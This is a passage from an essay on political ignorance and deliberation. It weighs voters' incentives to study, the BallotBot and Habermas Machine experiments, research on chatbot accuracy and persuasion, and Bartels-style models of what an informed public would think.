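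Fishkin and Bolotnyy point out that the largest effects on voting intentions in Dallas were among people without a college degree. They take this as a sign that deliberation awakens citizens whom ordinary politics leaves out. They may well be right, but the same pattern would appear if less educated participants were deferring to graduates. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by varying the share of graduates in each group and seeing whether the other participants' opinions change with it.

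### Questions that nobody has deliberated on for years

The Dallas schedule allowed about 15 hours for 47 proposals, or roughly 19 minutes each. People who can revise their views sensibly in that time can clearly learn, and Posner's pessimism looks wrong for questions about refugees or the minimum wage. But most adults already know some of the arguments on these questions and can watch what happens after a law passes.

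Organizers have begun to try newer subjects. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They favored using agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent finalizes an action. Participants could draw on familiar ideas about privacy and trust. They would have fewer such ideas to start from if asked who should own other stars, and some of the relevant philosophy would take far longer than a weekend to learn.

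Some citizens' assemblies, such as one of about 160 people in British Columbia, meet over several weekends, but Gelauff and colleagues say organizers have not yet fully explored longer online designs. No panel has worked for years on anything as remote as the sample proposal, so we don't know whether people's views on such a question would settle, keep changing, or depend on which arguments they heard first. An experiment could run several panels for three years, giving each a different initial briefing and letting all of them call whatever experts they liked. If the panels reached roughly the same conclusion, that would be reason to think people have a reflective verdict that a model could predict. If their conclusions were far apart, anyone who built a system to predict one of them would still have to justify choosing it over the others.

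## Checking whether ignorance would persist if people had abundant leisure

A three-year panel needs people who can spare three years. If machines did most of the world's work, nearly everyone might have that much time, and a long reflection lasting generations would probably happen in such a society. Downs's inequality, p × B > C, would then be easier to satisfy, because C is mostly the value of a person's time. But if p is almost zero, C has to be almost zero too, so we need to know how small p gets when billions of people vote.

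### How the chance of being decisive shrinks

Take a vote between options A and B with N other voters. Before the count, a forecaster can draw a probability curve over the share of the vote that A might get. Let f be the height of the curve at exactly one half. Possible results are 1/N apart, so the chance of a tie, which one more vote would break, is about

p ≈ f / N

If A's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%, f is 1/0.2, or 5. A voter in an electorate of 150 million then has a 1 in 30 million chance of being decisive. In a vote of the world's 5.8 billion adults the chance is 1 in 1.2 billion, and on a panel of 500 it is 1 in 100.

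The national figure is realistic. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used polls and state forecasts to estimate that an average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and that the chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

A voter's chance of being decisive, p, depends on f, which is close to zero when one side is almost certain to win. Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* gives a lower limit for other cases. Suppose the probability curve for the possible results has a single peak. In the half of the results that doesn't contain the peak, the curve can only rise toward the middle. That half covers N/2 results, and their total probability is at least u, the underdog's chance of winning. The curve is lowest at the middle when this probability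 is spread evenly, so p is at least 2u/N. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, each voter has at least a 1 in 5N chance of being decisive.

The philosopher Zach Barnett gets a higher limit by also assuming that at least half of upsets would be narrow, with a margin under ten points. A 10% chance of an upset then means at least a 5% chance of a vote share between 50% and 55%, so f is at least 1 and p is at least 1/N. Liron and Enoch examine Barnett's argument and accept this step.

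Some older estimates of the chance that one vote decides an election are very different. John Banzhaf put it at roughly 1 in √N, where N is the number of voters, and Jason Brennan at about 1 in 10^2,659 for an American presidential election. Both used a model in which every voter independently picks A with the same known probability. In a large electorate, this model puts nearly all the probability on vote shares very close to the expected one, which Banzhaf set at exactly one half and Brennan set slightly to one side. Ord points out that in 1985 a single vote settled control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters. Under Brennan's model, that should never happen in the lifetime of the universe.

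### Voters who care about other people

As the number of voters, N, grows, a selfish voter's reason to study disappears, but an altruist's may not, because the chance of being decisive falls in proportion to 1/N while the total benefit to everyone rises in proportion to N. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan made this argument about turning out to vote, and Gelman summarizes it in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024).

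To apply the argument to studying, we need to include how much studying improves the vote. Let b be what the better option is worth to each person, and let α be how much a voter values a stranger's dollar compared with their own. Let q be the amount by which study raises the voter's chance of picking the better option. If the decision affects N people, study is worth about

(f/N) × q × (b + αNb) ≈ f × q × α × b

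The approximation holds when N is large, and N has canceled out.

Suppose the better option is worth $1,000 to each person, and a voter values a stranger's dollar at one cent. Study raises the voter's chance of choosing well from 50% to 60%, so q is 0.1. With f at 5, the value of studying is as follows:

| Who votes | Chance of being decisive | Value of study to a selfish voter | Value to the mild altruist |
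| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million citizens | 1 in 30 million | 0.0003 cents | $5 |
| 5.8 billion adults | 1 in 1.2 billion | 0.000009 cents | $5 |
| A panel of 500, deciding for all 5.8 billion | 1 in 100 | $1 | $58 million |

Abundant leisure would hardly reduce a selfish voter's ignorance. Even someone who valued an hour of free time at one cent could justify studying for only 0.03 seconds before a world vote. Checking a ballot that an AI model had drafted for them would be just as hard to justify.

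The altruist has reason to study longer when free time is worth less. If study is worth $5, it justifies spending 15 minutes when an hour of free time is worth $20, but five hours when an hour is worth $1. Higher stakes also justify more study. If a permanent rule were worth $100,000 to each person, study would be worth $500, enough to justify 25 hours even at $20 an hour.

N doesn't cancel on the panel, because 500 people decide for billions. The calculation suggests why a panel member might work much harder than the same person would before an election, even though nobody really feels a $58 million incentive to read a briefing.

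The weakest assumption is that concern for others keeps growing in proportion to their number. Few people care a thousand times as much about a billion strangers as about a million. If a voter's concern grew only with the square root of the number of people, studying before the world vote would be worth less than a hundredth of a cent.

The value of q is uncertain too. If nobody can tell whether trustees will still honor a trust in 500 years, a week of reading might raise q by only 0.01, which would reduce the altruist's $5 to 50 cents. Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, cites an argument by Brennan and Christopher Freiman that voting to benefit others makes sense only for a small, well-informed minority. That is a fair objection to voting while uninformed, but a person could join that minority by studying.

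### When everyone learns a little

People may not need to study for long. If 5.8 billion people made independent errors, each would have to be right only 50.0013% of the time for the majority to be right about 98% of the time. *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli, 2003) models selfish voters who choose how much to learn. As the electorate grows, each voter's effort falls toward zero, as Downs expected. Yet the election can still serve the majority's interests if the first bits of information take almost no effort to acquire.

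This is encouraging for a society with plenty of leisure, but *On Political Information and Culture* (Heese) shows that the same voters can also end up badly informed. In its model, everyone wants the same outcome but nobody is sure which policy will produce it, and before studying, voters lean toward policy A. If few people study, most vote for A, and it wins so easily that studying seems pointless. If enough people study, the vote stays close enough to make studying worthwhile. Both patterns can sustain themselves even when a little information takes almost no effort to get.

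Heese suggests that a society's culture determines which pattern it gets. Some people follow the news because they consider it a duty, while others expect important news to reach them without effort. This could also explain why campaigns to inform voters often achieve little, since they make information easier to get without changing what people expect of one another. More free time could fail to make people better informed for the same reason.

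Both results depend on how sensibly people vote. Using a related model in *Ignorance and Naivete in Large Elections*, Martinelli found that when some voters don't consider what other people's behavior reveals, an election reaches the fully informed result only if information is free for at least some voters. Errors that voters share would still add up.

### Three explanations of ignorance

These models assume, as Downs and Somin do, that people are ignorant because they weigh what they would gain from learning against what they would give up. On this account, more free time should lead to more learning, but perhaps not much more, because an hour of study would still take the place of something else. A society without work would still have children, gardens, love affairs and games, and the games would probably be much better than ours. Gibbons notes that people can be rationally ignorant in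 this sense without calculating any odds. They may like other activities more, or find politics stressful.

In Cato Unbound's *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No*, the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman argues that most people don't choose to be ignorant, because they don't know how much they are missing. He takes some of his evidence from Somin's own book, which reports that 70% of American voters think their individual votes "really matter". In a Pew poll four months before the 2012 election, 90% of respondents said they already knew enough about Barack Obama to decide how to vote, and 69% said the same about Mitt Romney. People who think society is simple would have no reason to spend extra free time learning more about it.

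Friedman infers that these people can't be deliberately underinforming themselves, because by their own standards they know enough. That inference seems too quick, because their standard for "enough" may already reflect how little they expect to gain from knowing more, just as someone can know enough about a restaurant to order lunch there but not to buy it.

Gibbons argues that both explanations are right about different kinds of information. Someone who overhears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic plan, and doesn't look into it, has chosen not to know. But most people can't choose whether to read about the Lockean proviso, because they have never heard of it. Under this principle, a person may claim an unowned resource only if enough, and as good, remains for others. Not knowing the principle could matter a great deal in the sample proposal, because it bears directly on the first-use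 rule. An organizer can easily reduce this kind of ignorance by including the principle in a briefing.

Caplan's explanation gives the least hope that leisure would reduce ignorance. If people enjoy their political beliefs and suffer no personal consequences for being wrong, free time gives them more time to enjoy those beliefs. Gibbons cites research in which people gave up a chance to win money rather than face information that conflicted with their politics. On this view, leisure won't help unless people also suffer consequences for being wrong.

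The Dallas weekend is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of both Friedman and Caplan. Participants turned against some of their own parties' positions, and they later gained general knowledge, as one would expect if the event had shown them how much they didn't know. But leisure alone would not give people the briefings, experts and discussion that the participants had.

### What people do with free time and money

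An hour a week of reading about politics would use less than 3% of Americans' average leisure time, so lack of time can't be the main reason why the average American knows so little. It may well be the reason for people with two jobs and small children, who have far less leisure than average.

How people spend their extra hours also matters. Van Aelst et al. (2026) compared news habits in 18 Western countries and found that people who used traditional news media, especially public broadcasters, tended to know more about politics. Those who got news from social media and messaging apps typically knew less and had more misperceptions. These are correlations, and people who already know little may prefer social media. Still, if people spent their new leisure on social media, there would be no obvious reason to expect them to become better informed.

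Making information more expensive also reduces knowledge less than one might expect. Streyczek (2025), in *Political Effects of Newspaper Paywalls*, found that American newspapers' page views fell by 25% to 30% after they began charging for online articles in the early 2010s. In the counties most exposed to the change, people became only 1.6% to 2.4% less likely to answer questions about party affiliation correctly. Readers could get these basic facts elsewhere, so the result doesn't show how cost affects learning about harder subjects.

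Money might free people's attention even if they keep working. In an American experiment, nonprofits gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effect on political participation or engagement. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an increase in turnout as large as the usual turnout gap between people at those income levels. In interviews described in OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, people who avoided politics blamed hostility, disillusionment and a lack of mental energy, and one said that "my personal peace is more important". But the payments were temporary and too small for most people to stop working, so the trial is better evidence about the effects of a modest raise than about life without jobs.

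In a Finnish trial, by contrast, unemployed people who received an unconditional basic income in 2017 and 2018 became more likely to vote, according to PoliSciData's *Finland’s Basic Income Raised Voter Turnout, Especially Among Marginal Voters*. Free time probably wasn't the cause, because the comparison group was unemployed too. The Finnish money came from the state rather than from nonprofits, as the American money did, and people may take more interest in a government that has visibly helped them.

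Retirement is closer to a life of leisure. *Does retirement affect voluntary work provision?*, a 2022 study of Europe and the United States, used pension ages to separate the effect of retiring from differences between people who retire and people who don't. Retirement made people volunteer more often in every country studied. Australian research described by IZA World of Labor found that retirees' contact with their communities kept growing over time, although their trust in other people didn't change. Both results suggest that many people use free time for more than private amusement, though neither is about political knowledge.

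Retirees may still be a poor guide to a workless society, because they are older and have decades of work behind them. More worryingly, *The dynamic and heterogeneous effects of retirement on cognitive decline* finds, using data from 21 countries, that retirement itself considerably reduces cognitive ability. If jobs help keep people mentally sharp, a society without jobs would need another way to do so.

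A stake in politics seems to matter as much as free time. Campbell points out in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to be Active Citizens* that older Americans were once the least politically active age group and became highly active as Social Security, the public pension, expanded. The pension gave them both the means to stop working and a benefit to defend, so we can't tell from their history which mattered more.

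Being given the vote may also lead people to learn more about politics. Leininger et al. (2024) found that becoming eligible to vote led young people to discuss politics more with family and friends, use online tools that compare parties, and feel better informed. One extra ballot has almost no chance of deciding an election, so if people were calculating selfishly, becoming eligible should hardly change their behavior. Friedman's account fits this finding better, because people who think their votes matter would prepare to use them.

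Ancient Athens paid citizens to serve on juries and, later, to attend the assembly, which made it easier for poorer men to give up a day's work. But nobody tested what those men knew before and after, and Athens relied on slaves and excluded women, so it is weak evidence about what a whole population would learn.

### Which form of the premise could last for generations

In a society with abundant leisure, people would have time to inform themselves. Even now, they probably have time to learn about a question that comes up once in a lifetime.

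Even with abundant leisure, many people could remain uninformed by choice for centuries. They might prefer other pursuits, think the question simple, enjoy their present beliefs, or see that nobody else is studying. But the second premise of the argument for modeled participation concerns what people cannot do, so unwillingness does not support it. Someone who would rather play chess than read about property in space can still accept a place on a panel, and the chance to decide for billions of people might persuade them to do the reading. If they refuse, a model of their reflective verdict would predict what they would conclude if they did the thinking they had declined to do.

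Some questions may still be too complicated for ordinary people even after years of study. Gibbons thinks that whether incentives can overcome ignorance depends more on how complex the question is than on what caused the ignorance, and free time doesn't make a question simpler. A society could at least test this during a long reflection, by teaching people from childhood and seeing how much they could learn.

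## Helping citizens understand with AI instead of speaking for them

Augmentation means using AI to help people understand and discuss a question that they then decide themselves. A language model can explain a ballot measure in the voter's own language and answer questions about it in one evening, whereas preparing people to vote by teaching them from childhood takes years.

AI can explain an issue, mediate a discussion or summarize many contributions. Explaining reduces the effort of studying an issue, which is C in Downs's inequality. Mediating helps a group find what its members can agree on, which otherwise takes a skilled mediator and a lot of talk. Summarizing helps when officials don't have time to read every contribution. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a land-use dispute in Fort Collins, Colorado, in which residents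 sent the city more than 4,000 long responses. At three minutes each, one official would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read them. The city used AI to help analyze the responses.

### A chatbot against a voter guide

California mails its voters an official guide to the measures on the ballot. The November 2024 guide was 144 pages long. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested whether a chatbot would help voters more than the guide did. They recruited 1,463 California voters online and randomly assigned each to one of three measures: raising the minimum wage, allowing more rent control, or increasing penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half got the guide's pages on their measure, on screen. The other half got BallotBot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that drew its answers from the same pages.

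In the first survey, in October, participants answered five multiple-choice questions with the guide or chatbot open beside them, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers on the first page or two, and three were in-depth, with answers further on. About a week later, participants took a similar quiz without either aid. The BallotBot column in the table shows the guide group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

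| Result | Voter guide | BallotBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic questions correct | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions correct | 76% | 89% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Sure of a wrong in-depth answer | 25% | 11% |
| Opened information on another measure | 7% | 12% |
| Correct a week later, without the source | 66% | 66% |

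BallotBot cut errors on in-depth questions by more than half. Participants pasted quiz questions into the chatbot in about a third of their messages, so much of the improvement came from looking up answers. But looking things up is useful to a voter who fills in a mail ballot at home. For about one message in nine, BallotBot replied that it couldn't find the information, which is much better than making something up.

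The drop in overconfidence is harder to interpret, because it may not mean that BallotBot users became better judges of their own knowledge. They gave fewer wrong answers, so they had fewer chances to be sure of one.

A week later the advantage had disappeared. Participants could keep using their source between the surveys, and those who went back to BallotBot scored nine points higher on the second quiz than BallotBot users who didn't. Those who went back to the guide wrote better explanations of how they planned to vote. Ash and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may teach people enough to answer questions about a policy but not enough to argue well about it. That's possible, but participants chose whether to go back, and those who did may have been more motivated to begin with.

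After the election, 913 participants reported whether and how they had voted. BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout or votes. Its users were about nine points more likely to say they had voted for the rent-control measure, and the same was true of the measure on penalties. With fewer than 250 voters in each comparison, these gaps could easily be due to chance, but the study can't rule out a real effect either. It would be worrying if the same information moved votes by nine points just because it came from a chatbot. The sample was also unusual, since 80% of participants were highly educated and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by three to one.

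### Chatbots compared with other ways to learn

Most people would use a search engine rather than read a 144-page guide. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared AI with search in randomized trials of 2,858 people. Those who talked with an AI system and those who searched the web themselves learned about the same amount, and both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. This is reassuring about chatbots, but it also suggests that they are a modest improvement on tools that have left the public poorly informed for decades.

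Conversation with a chatbot may add little to a good written explanation. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of conversation and explanation, with about 4,300 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants judged images, some taken out of context, and then received links, a fixed explanation, a chatbot or no help. About a week later, they took another test unaided. As the title indicates, using the chatbot didn't always lead to metalearning, which roughly means learning how to judge such material for oneself.

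*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with language models, concludes that the user's engagement and political efficacy (the sense that one can understand politics and make a difference to it) matter more than the model's explanations. If this is right, better explanations will be least helpful to people who have given up on politics.

### How the Habermas Machine works

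Explanations help individuals, but a group also has to find out where its members agree. Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine for this purpose and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A session on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
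3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the most promising drafts.
5. The group ranks those drafts, and each person writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to draft and rank revised statements. The group ranks these too, then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

Suppose five people discuss traffic in a city center, and the system drafts three statements. Draft A supports a charge on all cars, draft B supports a charge that exempts residents, and draft C would improve the buses first. The second model predicts that two people rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, C, A. Only one person puts B first, but three of the five prefer B to A and three prefer B to C, so B wins. Comparing drafts in pairs can find a compromise that counting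 first choices would miss.

Now suppose the model makes one mistake and predicts A, C, B for one of the people who would really choose A, B, C. Three people now appear to prefer C to B, which changes the winner to C. In the Habermas Machine that person can still object, but a citizen model that made the same mistake would have cast the wrong vote.

In 2024 the developers reported that participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those by human mediators. The groups also ended less divided than they began, and the results held up in a sample representative of the UK. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. The language models in that study are now outdated, so today's could probably write better drafts.

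Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (2025) that participants may have liked the statements because they trusted the system to be objective, without understanding choices its designers had made, such as how it ranks drafts. An experiment could test this by explaining those choices to some groups and seeing whether they still endorse the statements. If support collapsed, much of the apparent agreement would have come from people deferring to the system.

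In their 2026 paper, the developers treat Fishkin's trilemma as partly a design problem. Equality requires the system to predict everyone's rankings equally well, which is difficult if it handles standard English better than other dialects. They suggest showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct any errors. To increase participation, they suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters. To improve deliberation, an AI assistant could supply facts and challenge weak claims, since the original machine was built to find agreement and didn't check whether people's claims were correct.

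These are sensible ideas, but the experiments involved groups of five at most. A plan for 1,000 people could have the same problem as layers of delegates, because a view left out of a table's statement stays out unless someone notices. The developers also warn that a statement written to please a large group might have little content.

### What summaries leave out

Large consultations have the same problem. In an example from Weinberg, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighborhood. A summary that ignored those 200 people would still describe 98% of the comments correctly. Weinberg recommends showing participants how the system categorized their comments and letting them report mistakes. People could then at least see when the system had lost their point in a category like "community impact".

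Even an accurate summary can take away work that people would have learned from. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that strengthen a human ability from tools that substitute for it. If organizers give a transcript to a language model and hand the group a finished list of themes, the group hasn't worked out for itself what it thinks. Giving the group a rough draft to correct would require it to do that work. BallotBot did poorly by this standard, because a week later its users were no more capable than the guide's readers. Still, a person who only needs to vote once on a measure may not mind forgetting the details.

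### Persuasion and wrong answers

A system that explains can also persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports an study in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and the models' factual claims were then checked. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked largely by getting models to supply more information, but they also made the models less accurate. This complicates augmentation, because voters will naturally take an abundance of facts as the sign of a good explanation.

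The UK trials found that people learned from AI whichever model and prompt the researchers used, so a persuasive chatbot doesn't always leave people misinformed. But whoever writes the chatbot's instructions has a lot of influence. A government or company that ran the AI tutor everyone used could push a whole electorate in one direction while each voter felt better informed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested whether a general warning before a conversation protects people from a model that is trying to change their minds. The warning helped, though people who learn to distrust every AI explanation may also ignore the accurate ones.

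Chatbots also get facts wrong. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a nonprofit's October test of seven chatbots. On practical questions about voting, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. Claude was wrong about a third of the time, Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active, but the nonprofit says the web version gave similar results. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers to broader questions about elections contained a factual error.

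How bad this is depends on what people would do otherwise. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters won't spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. A year earlier Velez would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but chatbots have since become more accurate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and one expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students with a search engine did as well.

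Velez would prefer tools that draw on a verified database, as BallotBot drew on the voter guide. This should prevent many errors, but it gives whoever compiles the database the same power as whoever writes a minipublic's briefing. Without such a database, a popular chatbot could give millions of people the same wrong answer, and errors that voters share don't cancel out. Errors that vary from person to person are less dangerous because they can cancel out, but they are harder to catch. Researchers tracking this think it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

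### Who would stay away

AI could make deliberation cheaper but also discourage people from taking part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarizing comments or checking facts, and randomly attributed each task to a human or to AI. People were less interested in taking part when the tasks were attributed to AI, and expected the deliberation to be worse.

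The reluctance was greatest among people who saw AI as risky, and it didn't follow the usual divisions by education or social background. So a forum that balanced its members by age, income and schooling could still end up full of people who like AI. That would be a serious bias if the forum were deciding how to regulate AI. But the respondents were reacting to a short description, and the offer of a free meal and a day's pay might change their minds.

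Those who do take part may benefit unequally. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. The odds of reporting a higher level of learning were 2.4 times as high for people who used chatbots every day as for those who rarely or never did. Participants judged their own learning, so chatbot enthusiasts may simply have rated the experience more generously.

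### Whether such tools take the politics out of politics

Some scholars of democracy object that these systems treat conflict as a failure of communication. A tenant and a landlord may understand each other perfectly and still want opposite things. They would never argue with each other in the Habermas Machine, because each of them writes only to the system. People who take part alone on a screen are also less likely to form the unions, parties and movements that could press for a result afterwards. Private companies own most of the tools, so a public that relied on them could end up discussing how to regulate technology companies through tools that such companies own.

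The criticism of the Habermas Machine seems fair, but other designs avoid it. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) reports an experiment in which people argued with each other directly while an AI assistant suggested ways to rephrase their messages. They could accept a suggestion, ignore it or edit their own text. The assistant improved the quality of the conversations. The Habermas Machine's developers also suggest that a mediator could state exactly where a group disagrees, which might help a tenants' union write its demands.

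Explaining a rent-control measure to tenants doesn't stop them from joining a union. The objection that AI discourages organizing is much more damaging to systems that predict tenants' votes for them, because those tenants might never learn that there was anything to organize about.

### Whether easier learning gives people a reason to learn

AI help makes studying easier, but it doesn't change a voter's chance of deciding the election. Ash and colleagues took an unusually direct measure of BallotBot's effect. They asked participants how much money they would need to answer one more question, using a procedure that rewards honest answers. The average was about 45 cents, and BallotBot didn't change it overall. The largest reduction, from about 45 cents to 33, was among people without a college degree who had just seen their quiz scores. Even 33 cents is about 2,000 times the sixtieth of a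 cent that the selfish voter in the earlier example could expect to gain from choosing the right candidate.

What participants did unpaid fits this calculation. They knew a second survey was coming, and Ash and colleagues sent them a reminder with a link to their source. Only about 13% of the guide group opened the source again during the week, and the BallotBot group was not significantly different. BallotBot users were more likely to look up a second ballot measure, but 88% of them didn't. They also spent 80% longer looking for answers to their own questions about the measure. Ash and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement, but chatting may simply have taken longer, since these users were no more likely to find an answer.

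National surveys show the same pattern. About four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information (Pew Research Center, 2026). But *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that just before the November 2026 midterms, only 8% were using them to find information about the elections. The effort of getting information can't explain most of that gap, because people who search with chatbots already have the tool and know how to use it.

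*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots this way, compared with 4% of older adults. Most of those users wanted to know candidates' positions or check something they had heard. Four in ten, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of US adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% sometimes do. But 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate. Distrust may be part of the reason, and using chatbots doesn't always remove it. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner (2026) reports that 57% of those who get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

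When people bring politics to an AI system, they mostly want help with a task. In the conversations analyzed in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seeking information, writing and handling documents made up almost 90% of what users asked for. Many users were dealing with taxes, courts or public services. This fits Downs's theory, because people get the whole benefit of understanding a tax form but almost none of the benefit of understanding tax policy.

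Making learning faster can still help. Some people avoid chatbots because they already learn from newspapers. And the mild altruist, to whom study was worth $5, would study if a tutor cut five hours of reading to 15 minutes, but not otherwise. AI help works best for people who have some reason to learn but not quite enough time. Everyone else also needs to be given a reason, such as being paid or getting one of 500 seats on a panel.

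### When help makes modeling unnecessary

Augmentation can fully replace modeled participation when people can be asked, have a reason to study, and can understand the question in hours or days rather than years. They also need sources that someone other than the tool's owner can check. A vote on the three rules for space resources could meet most of these conditions. Every adult could have two paid days with an AI tutor that explained the options in their own language, rival organizations could build competing tutors, and people could discuss the answers in small groups before casting their own votes.

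Using AI to help citizens understand isn't an alternative to having it speak for people who can't take part at all, such as adults with advanced dementia. It also wouldn't let everyone vote sensibly on 2,500 bills a year. If an AI tutor cut the work on each bill from 16 hours to one, a citizen would still need 2,500 hours a year, which is more than the average American's leisure time.

Questions that take years to understand are the hardest case. People can fill in a ballot by looking up answers with the chatbot open, but that wouldn't be enough for a subject like population ethics, where they have to remember one argument to follow the next.

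## Inferring what people would think on reflection

If a question takes years to understand, a system could try to predict what each person would conclude after studying it, instead of having everyone study it that long. It would have to collect what people say and do, work out which of their opinions rest on mistakes, correct the mistakes, and decide how far to take the corrections. Political scientists have done a simple version of this since the 1990s, using surveys and quiz scores.

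### Simulating an informed public

Imagine two nurses of the same age, income and religion who live in the same town. One follows politics closely and the other doesn't. If they vote differently, the informed nurse's vote is a clue to how the other might vote with more knowledge. The political scientist Larry Bartels turned this comparison into a statistical method in *Uninformed votes* (1996), a study of American presidential elections. With only one personal trait, the method uses an equation like this:

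P = a + bK + cD + d(K × D)

P is the probability that a person supports a policy. K is the person's knowledge, from 0 for the lowest quiz score to 1 for the highest, and D is 1 for people with the trait and 0 for everyone else. The last term lets the effect of knowledge differ between people with and without the trait. Researchers estimate a, b, c and d from a survey, then set K to 1 for everyone and leave D unchanged.

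In a survey about a fuel tax, D could mark the half of the public who drive to work. If the survey gives a = 0.4, b = 0.3, c = 0.1 and d = −0.4, and everyone's knowledge, K, is 0.5, then support is 55% among non-drivers and 45% among drivers, or 50% overall. Setting K to 1 raises support among non-drivers to 70% and lowers it among drivers to 40%, so the simulated informed public supports the tax by 55% to 45%.

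Real analyses include many traits and use a curve that keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Scott Althaus extended the method from votes to opinions on policy in a 1998 article and in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2022) applies the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a survey of 2,194 people. *As We Like It* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen 2023) analyzes the same survey with different models. *The Irrational Electorate* (Bartels) describes how much the overall results moved in the original study.

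| Opinions studied | Shift in the overall result |
| --- | --- |
| US presidential elections, 1972–1992 (Bartels) | 3 points on average |
| US policy questions (Althaus) | 6.5 points on average |
| EU referendum (Ahlstrom-Vij) | 5.1 points toward Remain |
| EU referendum (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen) | 9.7 or 10.6 points toward Remain |

Individuals moved further than these totals suggest, by about 10 points in Bartels's study and 12.8 in Althaus's, because many of their changes canceled out. The remaining changes reduced support for sitting presidents and Democrats. According to *Uninformed votes*, sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Althaus's simulated public was less conservative than the real one on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on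 morality and the limits of government. So the method doesn't shift opinion consistently to the left or the right.

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes letting such a simulation decide elections. Everyone could vote, but the estimate of how they would vote if informed would determine the result. This is modeled participation with a regression in place of a citizen model. Ahlstrom-Vij calls the proposal radical and incomplete, and asks only that people investigate it further.

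### What a quiz score stands in for

The two analyses of the referendum used the same survey, but one estimated informed support for Remain at 54.5% and the other at 57.8% or 58.7%, depending on the model. Somewhat reassuringly, all three estimates have Remain winning, which reverses the actual result. But when reasonable models differ by four points, the choice of model could decide the winner of a closer vote.

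Part of the disagreement is about what to hold constant. Althaus kept each person's party the same. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen think that learning about politics can change a person's party, so their preferred model leaves party out. If a Conservative would stop being one after learning more, Althaus's approach would still predict how an informed Conservative would vote, while theirs allows for the change of party. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that these choices are assumptions about "what makes us who we are". Some choice is necessary because a model that held nothing constant would predict the same opinion for everybody. The model also can't hold every attitude constant, since there would then be nothing to correct.

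Researchers can also take much more about voters as given than Althaus did. Bartels describes a study in which Richard Lau and David Redlawsk accepted voters' parties, policy positions and opinions of the candidates, and found that about 70% had picked the candidate who matched these best. Bartels rightly objects that those positions may contain errors too, but correcting them would require someone to decide which ones are wrong.

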